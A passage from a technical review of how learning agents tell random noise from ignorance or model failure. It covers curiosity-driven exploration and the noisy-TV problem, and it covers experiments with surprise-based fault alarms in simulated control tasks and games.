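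The guarantee also holds only for situations like those in training. The photograph test used pictures from the same collection as the training pictures. If the world changes after training, what the model learned about pairs is out of date as well.

### Learning the noise level while running

An agent that assumes a fixed noise level gives too many alarms when it moves to rougher ground. If the delivery robot expects errors of 0.1 cm, as on pavement, it gives an alarm on nearly every step on gravel. One fix is to let the model learn its noise level from recent errors.

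Many networks learn the noise level by minimizing Shannon surprise under a bell curve. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that do this when they predict future rewards. The loss is the surprise formula given earlier for a normal model, except that the network now sets the standard deviation σ. If the network cannot reduce the error, the best value of σ² is the average squared error, wherever that error comes from.

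Suppose the robot updates its noise level after every step with

new σ² = 0.98 × old σ² + 0.02 × (latest error)²

and the alarm fires when an error exceeds 2.576σ, which should happen on 1% of steps. When the robot moves from pavement to gravel, the alarm fires often at first. Then σ rises to about 1 cm, and the rate settles back to about 1%. The repair has removed the false alarms.

Suppose the robot stays on pavement and a fault adds 1 cm to every error. The average squared error is 1.01 cm², almost the same as on gravel. The alarm fires for about eight steps, until σ reaches 0.4 cm, and then stops. In the long run, the robot treats errors of up to 2.6 cm as normal, which is 26 times the real noise on pavement. If the fault grows gradually, by 0.001 cm a step, the alarm rate never rises above about 2%. After 1,000 steps, the robot is 1 cm off on every move, and few alarms have signaled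 the change.

The errors themselves still differ. On gravel they fall on both sides of zero, while the fault pushes them all the same way, which gives them an autocorrelation of about 0.99 at lag 1. The test for leftover patterns would detect the fault at once. A model that also learned its average error would detect it just as fast and correct for it. But if the fault pushed the robot left and right at random, the errors would look just like those on gravel.

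A designer can also set an alarm to go off when σ jumps on a familiar surface. This requires some way other than σ to check that the surface hasn't changed. The next section describes curious agents built to learn their noise level so that they stop seeking out random events.

### How well current methods separate the two

Most methods that report noise and ignorance separately start from a set of models, such as an ensemble of networks, and split the entropy of the combined forecast:

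entropy of the average forecast = average entropy of the models' forecasts + mutual information between model and outcome

The left side is the total uncertainty. Researchers interpret the first term on the right as noise and the second, which measures how much the models disagree, as ignorance. The second term is also the Bayesian surprise the agent should expect from the next outcome. If one network predicts a slip with probability 90% and the other with probability 10%, the total is 1 bit, with 0.47 bits of noise and 0.53 bits of ignorance. If both predict 50%, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it counts as noise. For the alternating source, the agent's models all end up predicting 50%, so the formula classifies a complete model failure as noise.

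Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, 2024) tested whether the two terms measure different things in practice. They rebuilt 19 methods for estimating uncertainty and tried them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Twelve of the methods provide a distribution over forecasts that the formula can split. For each of these twelve, they ranked the test photographs by noise and by ignorance and measured how closely the rankings agreed.

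When a method gave a photograph a high noise score, it nearly always gave it a high ignorance score too. The rank correlation between the two scores, where 1 means identical rankings, was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method on ImageNet and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods on CIFAR-10.

Some correlation is expected, because ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet and the networks have had less practice with them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this part at 0.45 at most by comparing the ignorance estimates with the actual disagreement between human labellers. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the entropy of an ordinary network's forecast and the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far a photograph lies from the training photographs in the network's internal representation. The Mahalanobis method had an advantage, since its designers' procedure tunes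 it on examples of the unfamiliar images. Its lead disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues made the test images somewhat more distorted than the tuning ones.

One likely reason for the high correlation is that, for a given difference between the networks' raw scores (their outputs before conversion to probabilities), both terms in the formula rise as the forecasts approach 50%. Suppose two networks' raw scores differ by 1. If both networks are confident, with probabilities of 98.9% and 97.1%, the formula gives 0.14 bits of noise and 0.003 bits of ignorance. If both are unsure, with 62% and 38%, the same difference gives 0.96 bits of noise and 0.04 bits of ignorance.

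*Position* (2025), which argues for rethinking uncertainty in language-model agents, reaches a related conclusion from several such studies. Estimates of noise detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as estimates of ignorance did, and estimates of ignorance predicted disagreement between human labellers about as well as estimates of noise did. Networks often spread probability more evenly across outcomes when an input is unfamiliar, which raises the noise estimate even though the cause is ignorance.

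These results come from classifying photographs, and Mucsányi and colleagues note that they tested only networks with plenty of training data. Their noise measure also needs several human labels for each picture, which few other datasets have. The evidence for agents is thinner. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find their way from the left half of a small grid to the right, then tested them in the opposite direction. Estimates of an agent's ignorance should fall as it gains experience and be higher in the unfamiliar direction. Estimates from an ensemble trained on different samples of the data did both. Estimates from dropout, which switches off random parts of one network to imitate an ensemble, did not do so reliably and sometimes rose with training. Moves in this grid had no random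 outcomes, so the experiment didn't test whether either method could tell ignorance from noise.

Charpentier and colleagues compared four methods for agents, partly on theoretical grounds. They wanted an agent's reported ignorance to shrink with experience and grow in unfamiliar worlds. They also wanted agents that explore according to ignorance to learn faster and cope better with new conditions than agents that explore according to noise. Only evidential networks met all these requirements. However, these networks learn from second-order losses of the kind that Bengs and colleagues criticized, and the evidential network in the photograph test underestimated its own error by a factor of eight or more. That result does not directly contradict the comparison, because the agents' networks predicted rewards instead of labels, but the theoretical comparison is weak evidence that the reported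 ignorance would be accurate.

### Whether the two-way division makes sense

The poor results could mean that the methods are bad, or that the division between noise and ignorance is itself faulty. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, warns that the distinction can be ambiguous and that researchers use the terms inconsistently. Researchers have used "epistemic uncertainty" to mean how sparse the training data are, how much the models disagree, and how much an observation would reveal. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that two terms cannot cover so many quantities, and proposes starting from the decisions that the predictions serve.

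Ignorance is usually defined as the uncertainty that more training data would remove, and it is usually measured by the mutual information in the formula above. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, claims that the definition contradicts the measure, and constructs a case in which the two disagree completely.

Suppose the cleaning robot works only in the hall. The kitchen floor is either always slippery or never slippery, with equal probability, and nothing in the hall gives any clue. The robot's uncertainty about the outcome of its first move in the kitchen is 1 bit. All of it is mutual information, since a robot that knew the condition of the floor would have no uncertainty. A million more moves in the hall would not reduce it, so by the definition it isn't ignorance, even though a single move in the kitchen would remove it.

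Young therefore divides uncertainty into three kinds: noise, ignorance that more data from the same source would remove, and ignorance that only data from another source would remove. In practice, the boundary between the last two is gradual. If one move in 10,000 takes the robot into the kitchen, an average of 0.90 bits of the original uncertainty remains after 1,000 moves.

New data can even turn noise into ignorance. If a hidden bit and an outcome are independent fair coin flips, knowing the bit does not help predict the outcome, so the outcome's 1 bit of uncertainty is noise. If a sensor then reports only whether the two match, the outcome still has 1 bit of uncertainty, but that uncertainty is now ignorance because knowing the hidden bit would reveal the outcome.

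Defenders of the usual definition can reply that "more data" was always meant to include data from the kitchen. Young answers that researchers assume otherwise in practice. They check a new estimate of ignorance by showing that it shrinks as they add data from the same source, and at least one popular method builds this shrinkage into its formula. The contradiction therefore matters most for methods that rely on this shrinkage. An agent that keeps explicit beliefs about the kitchen would correctly report 1 bit.

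Ensembles have a more serious problem. Young proved that if training leads every network to the best possible forecast, they all give the kitchen 50%, so their disagreement falls to zero while the robot's real ignorance stays at 1 bit. In experiments, the disagreement fell by a factor of about a thousand while the true ignorance stayed constant. When the networks instead fit a limited set of data exactly, their disagreement depends on their random starting weights, and a training setting controls its scale. In neither case does the disagreement measure how much the agent doesn't know.

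An agent with a surprise alarm is especially likely to have this kind of ignorance. If the alarm makes the robot turn back whenever it nears the kitchen, the robot keeps collecting data from the hall. Its uncertainty about the kitchen stays at 1 bit until a person tells it about the kitchen floor or lets it try one move there.

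## Experiments with curious agents and the noisy TV

Researchers who study exploration build agents that, unlike the robot that turns back at the kitchen, go towards whatever their model predicts badly. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of some reward as it can, and they pay the reward for surprise. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used

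reward = −log p(features of the next observation | current observation, action)

This is Shannon surprise, computed on a compressed description of the image. In practice they measured it as squared prediction error.

A curious agent goes where the score that would set off an alarm is high. If the score is high for mere randomness, the agent goes to the random part of its world and stays there, and the experimenter can detect the mistake by counting its visits to each place. This test needs no threshold, and the experimenter knows which surprising outcomes were noise because they built the source of randomness.

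### From Schmidhuber's agents to a television in a maze

In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed a remedy for agents drawn to noise. A second module predicted the world model's error, and the agent's reward was the amount by which this prediction fell after each step. In a random part of the world, the predicted error settles at a constant level, so the reward falls to zero.

He tested this in a small world with 100 states, where some responses to the agent were random and others were fixed. The model's error on the fixed responses fell up to ten times faster than when the agent explored at random. He did not report a comparison with the earlier agent that sought out errors, so the test shows that the new reward helped, but not how badly the old one failed.

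The noisy-TV problem is named after a thought experiment about an agent that cannot stop watching a television showing static. Burda and colleagues tested it in a real experiment. They had first trained agents on curiosity alone, with no other reward, in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari video games. With one kind of image features, the agents scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. Random events had not trapped the agents in any of the games, so the researchers built an environment where they expected this to happen.

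The agent started in the furthest room from the goal in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It earned one point for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Agents trained only on that point never found the goal, whereas agents that also received the curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time.

The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Burda and colleagues report that this "drastically slows down learning", although agents that trained for long enough sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently. The goal reward may have helped by giving agents a reason to leave the television once they had stumbled on the exit.

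The channel-changing action matters because one of the two kinds of features in the test, inverse dynamics features, already had some protection against noise. These features come from a network that learns to guess which action the agent took from the images before and after it, so they keep mostly what the agent's actions affect. They would exclude leaves moving in the wind but include a television with a remote control. The other kind came from a network with fixed random weights, and agents using either kind slowed down.

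### A perfect forecast does not help

Burda and colleagues point out that the trap would remain even with a perfect model. The average reward would then equal the entropy of the outcome, so the agent would look for the most random events it could find.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove this for a small example. A machine has a bell that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. When the agent starts the machine, it must choose between two permanent modes. In inspection mode, the display immediately shows whether the bell will ever ring and then stays dark. In play mode, the display never shows whether the bell will ring, but it keeps showing digits that depend on the agent's button presses, in colours chosen by a fair coin.

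The first display gives two bits of surprise in either mode. After that, play mode gives one bit of pure noise with each display update, and inspection mode gives none. Viteri and colleagues show that an agent with a correct Bayesian forecast, rewarded with Shannon surprise, always earns the most reward by skipping the inspection, as long as later rewards count even slightly less than earlier ones. The agent therefore misses the one piece of information that only inspection provides, because no finite period of silence proves that the bell will never ring.

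A reward for rarely seen observations fails in the same machine. If the agent's reward for each observation is the inverse square root of one plus the number of times it has seen that observation, every optimal policy over 64 steps or more also skips the inspection. This result applies to agents that maximize their reward perfectly, and a real learning agent might inspect the machine by accident early in training.

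### Four sources of prediction error

The same year as the maze experiment, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, listed four reasons why a network's prediction error can be high:

1. The network has seen few similar examples.
2. The thing it predicts is random.
3. The network lacks necessary information, or belongs to a class of models too limited to fit the truth.
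4. Training has failed to find the best predictor in that class.

The first three correspond to ignorance, noise and model failure. The fourth is additional to these and matters in practice, because a network that could represent the truth may still learn something less accurate. A surprise alarm should also detect this problem, since a plan based on a badly trained model is no safer than one based on the wrong kind of model.

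A curious agent should respond only to surprise caused by a lack of examples, because more data will fix it, whereas a monitor for model failure should respond to surprise caused by a limited or badly trained model. Both should ignore noise, but they have no other requirement in common, so experiments with curious agents can directly test only whether an alarm score ignores noise.

Burda and colleagues' own repair gives up predicting the world. A target network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers from the same observation:

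reward = ‖ predictor(o) − target(o) ‖²

The predictor's error is large for observations unlike those it has trained on. The target always gives the same answer for the same observation, and the predictor is able to copy it, so neither randomness in the target nor a model unable to fit it causes error. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where points are very hard to earn by chance, agents trained with this error as their only reward consistently found more than half of the rooms. The best agent that also received game points often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

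The method assumes that a noisy source soon runs out of new things to show, which is true of a television with a handful of channels but not of one with an endless supply of pictures. In two video games, Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action that replaced the next frame with a photograph from CIFAR-10, and this trapped the agents that used random network distillation.

A more basic defect for an alarm is that the method detects novelty but doesn't predict what an action will do. If a worn switch starts failing ten times as often, the robot still sees only the familiar results, a light on or off, so the score stays low.

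### Subtracting a learned noise level

Mavor-Parker and colleagues kept prediction error as the reward but subtracted an estimate of the noise. Their aleatoric mapping agents use one network with two outputs, a forecast of each value in the next observation and a forecast of its variance, σ². The reward is

reward = average over all values of [ (error)² − η σ² ]

where η sets how much of the estimated noise to subtract. The network learns both outputs by minimizing nearly the same surprise formula as the delivery robot that learned its noise level from recent errors. The only difference is a weight λ on the term that discourages large variances.

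They first tested the idea on pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same picture, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary network's error stayed much higher on the random pairs, so a curious agent would have preferred them indefinitely. With the variance subtracted, both kinds of pair ended up with equal rewards.

The next test used agents in small simulated worlds of four or six rooms, where one action turned on a "TV" that filled about half of the next observation with random values. Without the TV, agents rewarded for plain error and agents with the subtraction visited similar numbers of places. With it, the plain-error agents visited far fewer, while the agents with the subtraction were almost unaffected. The same happened in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, where the TV showed photographs. In those games, the agents with the subtraction also did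 better than random network distillation and inverse dynamics features when the TV was present, but worse than both when it was absent.

The settings suggest that subtracting the estimated variance did more than cancel noise. In the two video games, λ was 1 and η was 2. If the network has learned the variance correctly, the average reward from a noisy source is σ² − 2σ² = −σ², which gives the agent a reason to avoid noise rather than just ignore it. In the simulated rooms, λ was 0.1, which makes the best variance estimate ten times the average squared error. The researchers set negative rewards to zero there, so a transition earned a reward only if its error was more than about three times its usual size.

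Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found an unintentional trap in the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, and leaving a maze and coming back moves the banks to new positions. A curious agent using inverse dynamics features learned to go in and out continually while dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither the new positions nor the explosions. Its game score rose, since banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it covered much less of the maze. With the noise subtracted, the agent covered more of the maze and scored worse. Atari games are largely deterministic programs, so much of this "noise" was probably information hidden inside the game, which the agent could not access and which was therefore equivalent to noise for its purposes.

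The method assumes that noise follows a bell curve and that the network can predict the curve's width from the situation. Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn that the variance estimate may be unreliable in unfamiliar situations, so a newly discovered television can still attract the agent until the estimate improves. They also cannot guarantee that the network subtracts only noise, because any error it cannot reduce ends up in σ², as happened with the robot whose fault was counted as part of its learned noise level.

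### Disagreement within an ensemble

*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) trains several networks to predict the next observation and pays the agent for the variance among their predictions:

reward = average over networks of (prediction − mean prediction)²

The formula does not include the outcome itself, so a noisy outcome cannot raise the reward directly. Suppose a pixel is black or white at random, coded 0 or 1. The best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 however much the agent learns. If each network estimates the average from its own sample of n outcomes, the variance between the networks is about 0.25/n. That is about 0.0025 after 100 outcomes and 0.000025 after 10,000.

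Mavor-Parker and colleagues ran a simple simulation in which an agent chose between sampling a smooth curve and sampling a region of fresh random values. The disagreement among the networks fell in both regions. The variance learned by their own method fell on the curve but stayed high in the random region, because it estimates the noise.

Researchers still reward agents for disagreement among predictors. *InDRiVE* (2025), a method for training the world model of a simulated driving agent, adds a group of small networks that predict the model's next latent state and rewards the agent for the average variance of their predictions. The method keeps the training of these networks from changing the world model, so that their disagreement reflects what the model hasn't learned.

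Disagreement works as a signal only if noise averages out, which requires the networks to represent the noisy source as the same thing each time. The agent will keep watching a television as long as the networks treat every new picture as a new situation. The method also needs more computation than the others because it trains several networks. Like all scores that compare models, it can't raise an alarm about a mistake that the networks share, because their predictions agree.

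### Learning progress

A reward for learning progress pays for the improvement that an observation brings. The simplest way to measure it is to train the model on the latest outcome and see how much the error on that outcome fell:

reward = error before the update − error after the update

This formula still rewards random noise. If the model predicts 0.5 for the random pixel and moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards each outcome, the error falls from 0.5 to 0.45 whichever value appears, so the reward is 0.05. The model is no better at predicting the next value, but every later visit also gives a reward of 0.05 on average. A pixel that is always white gives 0.05 at first too, but its reward falls by a tenth with each visit, so the random pixel eventually gives more. The random pixel attracts the agent much less than it does when the reward is plain error, but the attraction never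 disappears if the model keeps learning at a fixed rate.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, avoid the flaw by never scoring a model on an outcome that it has already trained on. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, updates its world model at intervals. A second network learns how large the previous version's errors were in each situation, and the reward compares that with the current version's error on a fresh outcome:

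reward = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

Here "error" is the mean squared error. If an update cuts it from 0.08 to 0.04, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. For the random pixel, the error is 0.25 before and after the update, so the reward is zero on average.

Hou and colleagues prove that an idealized version of this reward is always at least a fixed multiple of the information gain (the Bayesian surprise of the new data) and is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. The proof assumes bell-shaped noise of the same size in every situation. The second network is necessary because the reward could be negative even for informative data if the formula used the error of one particular earlier model instead of an expected value.

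On pairs of handwritten digits, the rewards for random and fixed pairs both reached zero after about 150 training steps. The aleatoric mapping method took about 400 steps. Until then, its rewards for the two kinds of pair differed, so an agent would have favoured the random pairs for a time.

The researchers then tested pure exploration in a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit. In one version, a wall of the middle room showed random static. In another, the view changed to a random photograph whenever the agent chose to do nothing. Learning Progress Monitoring visited the most places in both, averaging 1,434 with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs over ten runs. Without noise, a rival method did best, with 1,276 places. It rewards observations that would take a long time to reach from earlier ones in the same run.

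Across the three versions, Learning Progress Monitoring averaged 1,348 places, 7.6% more than the next best method. From these figures, it must have visited about 1,269 places in the maze without noise, 165 fewer than with the noisy wall. Static should not help an agent explore, so differences of this size may arise by chance, and the lead of 95 places is weak evidence that the method explores better. The evidence that it is robust to noise is stronger. All the rival methods got noticeably worse in the noisy mazes. On the Atari game Space Invaders, where doing nothing again brought up a random photograph, the method that had scored highest without noise lost its entire score, while Learning Progress Monitoring lost 3.9%.

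The method assumes that the noise level stays constant. If the static on a television gradually fades, the current errors are smaller than the second network predicts, and the agent gets a reward as if it had learned something. Each halving of the squared error adds about 0.69 to the reward, the same amount as a halving that comes from real learning.

### Separating noise from novelty in hindsight

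*Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) tries to remove the unpredictable part of an outcome before computing the prediction error. After seeing the outcome of each step, the agent produces a short code for whatever it could not have known beforehand and gives this code to the predictor as an extra input. The agent's reward depends only on the error that remains. For a coin toss, the code would record heads or tails, so the predictor would make no error and the agent would get no reward.

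The code must be limited, because a code that recorded the whole outcome would leave no error anywhere and the agent would have nothing to explore. It should contain only what the agent's situation and action do not determine. This is meant to cover both noise that belongs to a place, like a wall of static, and noise that the agent causes, like a channel change. The researchers added this idea to BYOL-Explore, an existing curiosity method, and named the result BYOL-Hindsight.

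This method assumes that a network can isolate the part of an outcome that was unpredictable in principle. A hard but regular pattern, such as the binary digits of π, would probably end up in the code along with the coin tosses. If the code misses some of the noise, that noise still counts as error and can attract the agent.

### A half-random grid

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, compared several of these rewards in a world simple enough to calculate the right answer. They start from the total improvement that the model makes on everything the agent has seen. When they add this up over the whole of training, most terms cancel, and each visit contributes its error at that moment minus the error that the finished model would make on it. The finished model does not exist yet, so a small extra network, the critic, learns to predict that final error:

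reward = current error − critic's estimate of the final error

Plain curiosity uses the same formula with the estimate set to zero. The simplest form of learning progress uses the error just after the update as the estimate.

The world is a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each showing a picture of 200 black or white pixels. In the left half, every cell has a fixed picture, and neighbouring cells have shifted copies of the same pattern. In the right half, each visit brings 200 new random pixels. The best forecast there is 0.5 for every pixel, which leaves an error of √200 × 0.5 ≈ 7.07, the noise floor, whatever pixels appear. The agent starts on the noisy side and moves one cell at a time, and its world model takes one training step per move.

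After 35,000 moves, Bhaskara and Wang measured the model's error on the learnable cells only. The table gives this error, averaged over five runs, and the share of late moves the agent spent in the learnable half.

| Reward | Final error on learnable cells | Late moves in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Error minus the true noise floor (needs inside knowledge) | 1.74 | 95% |
| Error minus critic, network | 1.86 | 71% |
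| Error minus critic, lookup table | 1.91 | 32% |
| Random network distillation on the cell's position | 2.22 | 53% |
| None, random moves | 2.35 | 43% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 | 32% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 59% |
| Random network distillation on the picture | 6.84 | 1% |
| Plain prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |

The 7.11 for plain prediction error is close to the noise floor because a model that predicts 0.5 for every pixel has an error of 7.07 on any black-and-white picture, fixed or random. The agent went to the noisy half and stayed there, so its model learned to predict 0.5 everywhere, including for the cells it no longer visited. An error of 1.86 is about what a model would have if it got three or four of the 200 pixels completely wrong.

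The critic learned quickly because it had to predict one number per cell instead of 200. Its estimate for the noisy cells was within 5% of the true floor after 400 moves. The agent with the network critic brought its error below 3 after 13,400 moves, compared with 21,700 for the best rival.

Random movement did better than four of the curiosity rewards. Bhaskara and Wang explain that the grid has no obstacles and the learnable half begins next to the starting cell, so a random walk soon reaches it. Random movement would do much worse in a maze. One-step learning progress did worse than random movement on average, as one would expect if noisy cells keep producing a small reward.

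Even in this very simple world, the places an agent visits are only a rough guide to what its model learns. The agent with visit counts spent more of its late moves in the learnable half than the random agent did, yet its model's error was more than twice as large. The agent with the lookup-table critic spent only a third of its late moves there and still had one of the lowest model errors. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the visit-count agent's poor result to the time it wasted on noisy cells, but the random agent wasted more. The order of the visits may also matter, since a network that takes one training step per move can forget cells it learned earlier.

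The critic also shares part of the flaw in one-step progress. The errors it trains on are slightly too low because they are measured just after the model has learned from the same picture, so the noisy half may keep producing a small reward. This could account for some of the gap between 71% and 95%. A television in a new place can attract the agent until the critic has learned its noise level, but each visit trains the critic, so the attraction should wear off. Bhaskara and Wang compared only rewards from a single model, so they did not test ensembles. They have not yet tried their method in worlds with realistic images.

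### From exploration to alarms

Raw prediction error fails as an alarm in the grid for the same reason a single threshold failed for the die and the switch. An alarm on raw error would need a threshold above 7.07 to avoid going off in the noisy half. It would then miss a change of ten pixels in a learned picture, because a model that had learned the picture perfectly would have an error of only √10, or about 3.2. Subtracting the critic's estimate would bring the noisy cells to about zero and leave the changed cell at 3.2.

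It is harder to infer how well a repaired score would work as an alarm, because a curious agent needs less from it. The agent adds up its reward over thousands of steps, so a score that averages zero on noise is good enough, but an alarm has to act on one step or a few. Suppose the delivery robot, whose position errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 cm on pavement and 1 cm on gravel, uses the score (error)² − σ² with the correct variances. The score averages zero on both surfaces, so a curious robot would have no reason to prefer gravel. But a threshold that gives 1% false alarms on gravel has to be 5.6 cm², and a fault that adds 1 cm to every error on pavement scores only about 1 cm², so the alarm would miss it.

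An agent that always goes where it expects the most reward may spend nearly all its time at a source that gives only slightly more than the rest, a difference that an alarm with a sensible margin could ignore. The time an agent spends near the television is therefore a poor measure of how often an alarm would fire there. None of these studies reports a false-alarm rate or a miss rate.

The model could also learn most of the learnable parts of these worlds, so the experiments hardly test the third item on the list of four. Bhaskara and Wang say that when a network is too limited to learn something, the critic's estimate includes that error as well. They regard this as an advantage because the agent stops wasting time on what its model cannot learn, but an alarm that relied on the estimate would miss the error.

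Suppose one cell of the grid switched between a picture and its exact negative on alternate visits. The world model receives only the cell's position, so its best prediction would be 0.5 for every pixel and its error would stay at 7.07, the same as in a noisy cell. The critic would learn this value, the reward would fall to zero and the agent would leave. An experimenter who tracked only the agent's movements would count this as success at ignoring noise, even though the alternation is predictable.

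The opposite change would also go unnoticed. If a noisy cell got stuck on an all-white picture, the error would at first still be 7.07. As the model learned the picture, its error would fall below the critic's estimate and the reward would turn negative, which Bhaskara and Wang's agent treats as zero. In all the experiments described here, the world's rules stayed the same throughout each run, so there was no fault for a monitor to detect.

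## Experiments with alarms in simulated control and games

Studies of alarms introduce faults, unlike the experiments with curious agents. Researchers train an agent in a simulator and then change the simulator, for instance by locking a door that used to open or making a robot's joints stiffer. They record whether the alarm goes off and how soon, and they run the agent in the unchanged simulator to count false alarms.

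In these studies, an alarm counts as false if it goes off when the experimenter has changed nothing. But a learned model of a simulated robot is never exactly right, so some of these "false" alarms come from parts of the world that the model learned badly. The number of false alarms also depends on how random the unchanged simulator is. Testing whether an alarm can tell noise from a wrong model requires a world with plenty of randomness that the model has already learned, and most of the studies have no such world.

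### An alarm without a threshold

A designer who picks a threshold has to guess how large the faults will be. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, designed an alarm that avoids the guess. Their agents use DreamerV2, a system that learns a world model and trains the agent's behaviour inside it. The alarm goes off when the latent-state version of Bayesian surprise, on the left below, exceeds a limit that the agent calculates afresh at each step:

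KL(full ‖ history) > KL(full ‖ nothing) − KL(full ‖ image)

Here "full" is the latent state inferred from both the agent's history and the current image, "history" is the forecast from the history alone, "image" is the state inferred from the image with an empty history, and "nothing" is the forecast with neither. The left side measures how much the image adds to what the agent remembers, and the right side measures roughly how much it would add for an agent with no memory. Useful memory should reduce how much the image adds, so when the image adds more than it would without memory, the memory was misleading.

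When the image alone reveals the state, the last term is zero, and the alarm goes off if the state was less probable under the forecast made with history than under the forecast made without it. Bayes factor surprise similarly compares an experienced agent with a beginner, but here the beginner is the same network with its memory emptied.

Suppose the latent state records the face of the eight-sided die. Both forecasts give each face a probability of one eighth, so the die adds 3 bits to both sides. These cancel, and the alarm stays off. If the image also shows which of four equally common rooms the agent is in, the right side rises to 5 bits, while the left side stays at 3 because the agent remembers the room.

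The switch is a harder case. Suppose its light is on at half of all steps. An agent that has just pressed the switch expects the light with a probability of 99%, but without its memory it would expect the light with a probability of 50%. Each failure therefore has a surprise of 6.64 bits with memory and 1 bit without it, so even a working switch sets off a false alarm on 1% of presses. A die that always shows a five never sets off the alarm.

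Zollicoffer and colleagues derive the inequality for a correct model whose latent surprise is zero at every step. If the latent state records a fair coin toss, even a correct model has 1 bit of latent surprise per toss. The derivation therefore covers only worlds where the latent state records nothing random. They also warn that KL divergence is not a true distance, so the inequality may fail when nothing in the world has changed.

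### False alarms in the original worlds

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in a small grid world, four Atari games and four control tasks with simulated machines. They then ran each agent for 300 episodes in altered versions of its world. In some versions, cars became invisible, a boxer lost the use of one arm or a walking figure's thighs grew longer.

The main competing method, which Danesh and Fern proposed in 2021, uses an ensemble of five recurrent quantile networks. The ensemble draws sample predictions for every observed feature, and the score is the average distance between the samples and the outcome. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) procedure adds up the scores over time and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The designer has to choose the threshold and an allowance for normal drift. A simpler method compares the image that the world model predicted with the one it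 reconstructs after receiving the real image, and it also needs a threshold. The researchers tuned the competing methods' settings for each world. The table gives the false-alarm rates in the original worlds.

| World | Latent-state alarm | Image comparison | Quantile networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | at most 1% | 4% | 17% |
| Kangaroo | at most 1% | at most 1% | 39% |
| Freeway | at most 1% | at most 1% | 24% |
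| Seaquest | at most 1% | at most 1% | 43% |
| Grid world with door and key | at most 1% | 3% | 52% |
| Control tasks, average | at most 1% | at most 1% | 27.5% |

The quantile networks had an average false alarm rate of 30.8% over the Atari games. Their worst rate was 68%, on a task of balancing a pole on a cart. They also reacted to faults within about six steps on that task, but an alarm that goes off most of the time will always react quickly. Their underlying score still separated normal from altered runs better than the latent-state score did for three of the six changes to the pole task, so much of the gap in false alarms may come from the CUSUM settings.

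The latent-state alarm's low rates are weak evidence of how it handles noise, because the original worlds probably contained little of it. Moves in the grid world have fixed results, Atari games are largely deterministic programs, and the control tasks follow simulated physics. The agent's own choices may be random, but the world model receives them as input. Zollicoffer and colleagues do not report how random the worlds were. The image comparison, a plain threshold on prediction error of the kind that fails when noise varies between situations, also stayed at or below 1% in most of these worlds.

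One of the faults tested was strong random noise added to the observations in the control tasks. The latent-state score detected it with an AUROC of at least 0.91 in all four tasks. This was a correct detection, since the model had not learned to expect the noise. A test of whether the alarm stops once the model has learned the noise would have been more informative.

### The back of a door

The alarm also goes off when the agent lacks experience. In the grid world, the agent always walked from the left side of a door to a goal on the right, so it never looked back at the door. Zollicoffer and colleagues then started it on the right and disabled the goal. Only detections of the disabled goal counted as correct, but the alarm often went off when the agent saw the back of the door. The alarm's accuracy was 49%, compared with 46% for the image comparison and 21% for the quantile networks.

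When Zollicoffer and colleagues trained an agent from both sides of the door, accuracy rose to 91%. The door had not changed, so the first result came from gaps in the agent's training. They leave open whether an alarm caused by such a gap should count as an error, though an overseer who received it would probably look for a broken door.

### Errors in normal running

In some simulated worlds, detectors raise many false alarms even when no randomness has been deliberately added. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) trained agents on four simulated walking machines and a separate network to predict each machine's next readings. After the first 300 steps of each 1,000-step run, Hong added a growing error to the velocity readings. The detectors compared the network's squared prediction error with its level in those first 300 steps. One type tracked a running average, another the variance,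 and a third the share of unusually large single errors.

On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the detectors went off in 12–44% of runs at the weakest drift, 0.0001 per step, which Hong used instead of zero drift to measure this rate. Even after 700 steps that drift adds up to only 0.07, so most of these alarms were probably false. At a drift of 0.003 per step, the settings that detected more faults also gave more false alarms, and none did meaningfully better than chance.

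The average size of the normal errors did not predict which machines gave detectors trouble. Walker2d had an average squared error of 0.095, lower than HalfCheetah's 0.163, yet most detectors worked well on HalfCheetah. Detectors seem to struggle when the errors are irregular. A detector that learns its normal range from 300 steps will be wrong if the next 700 contain a kind of stumble that the first 300 did not.

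Hong corrected the detection rates for chance with

corrected rate = (detection rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

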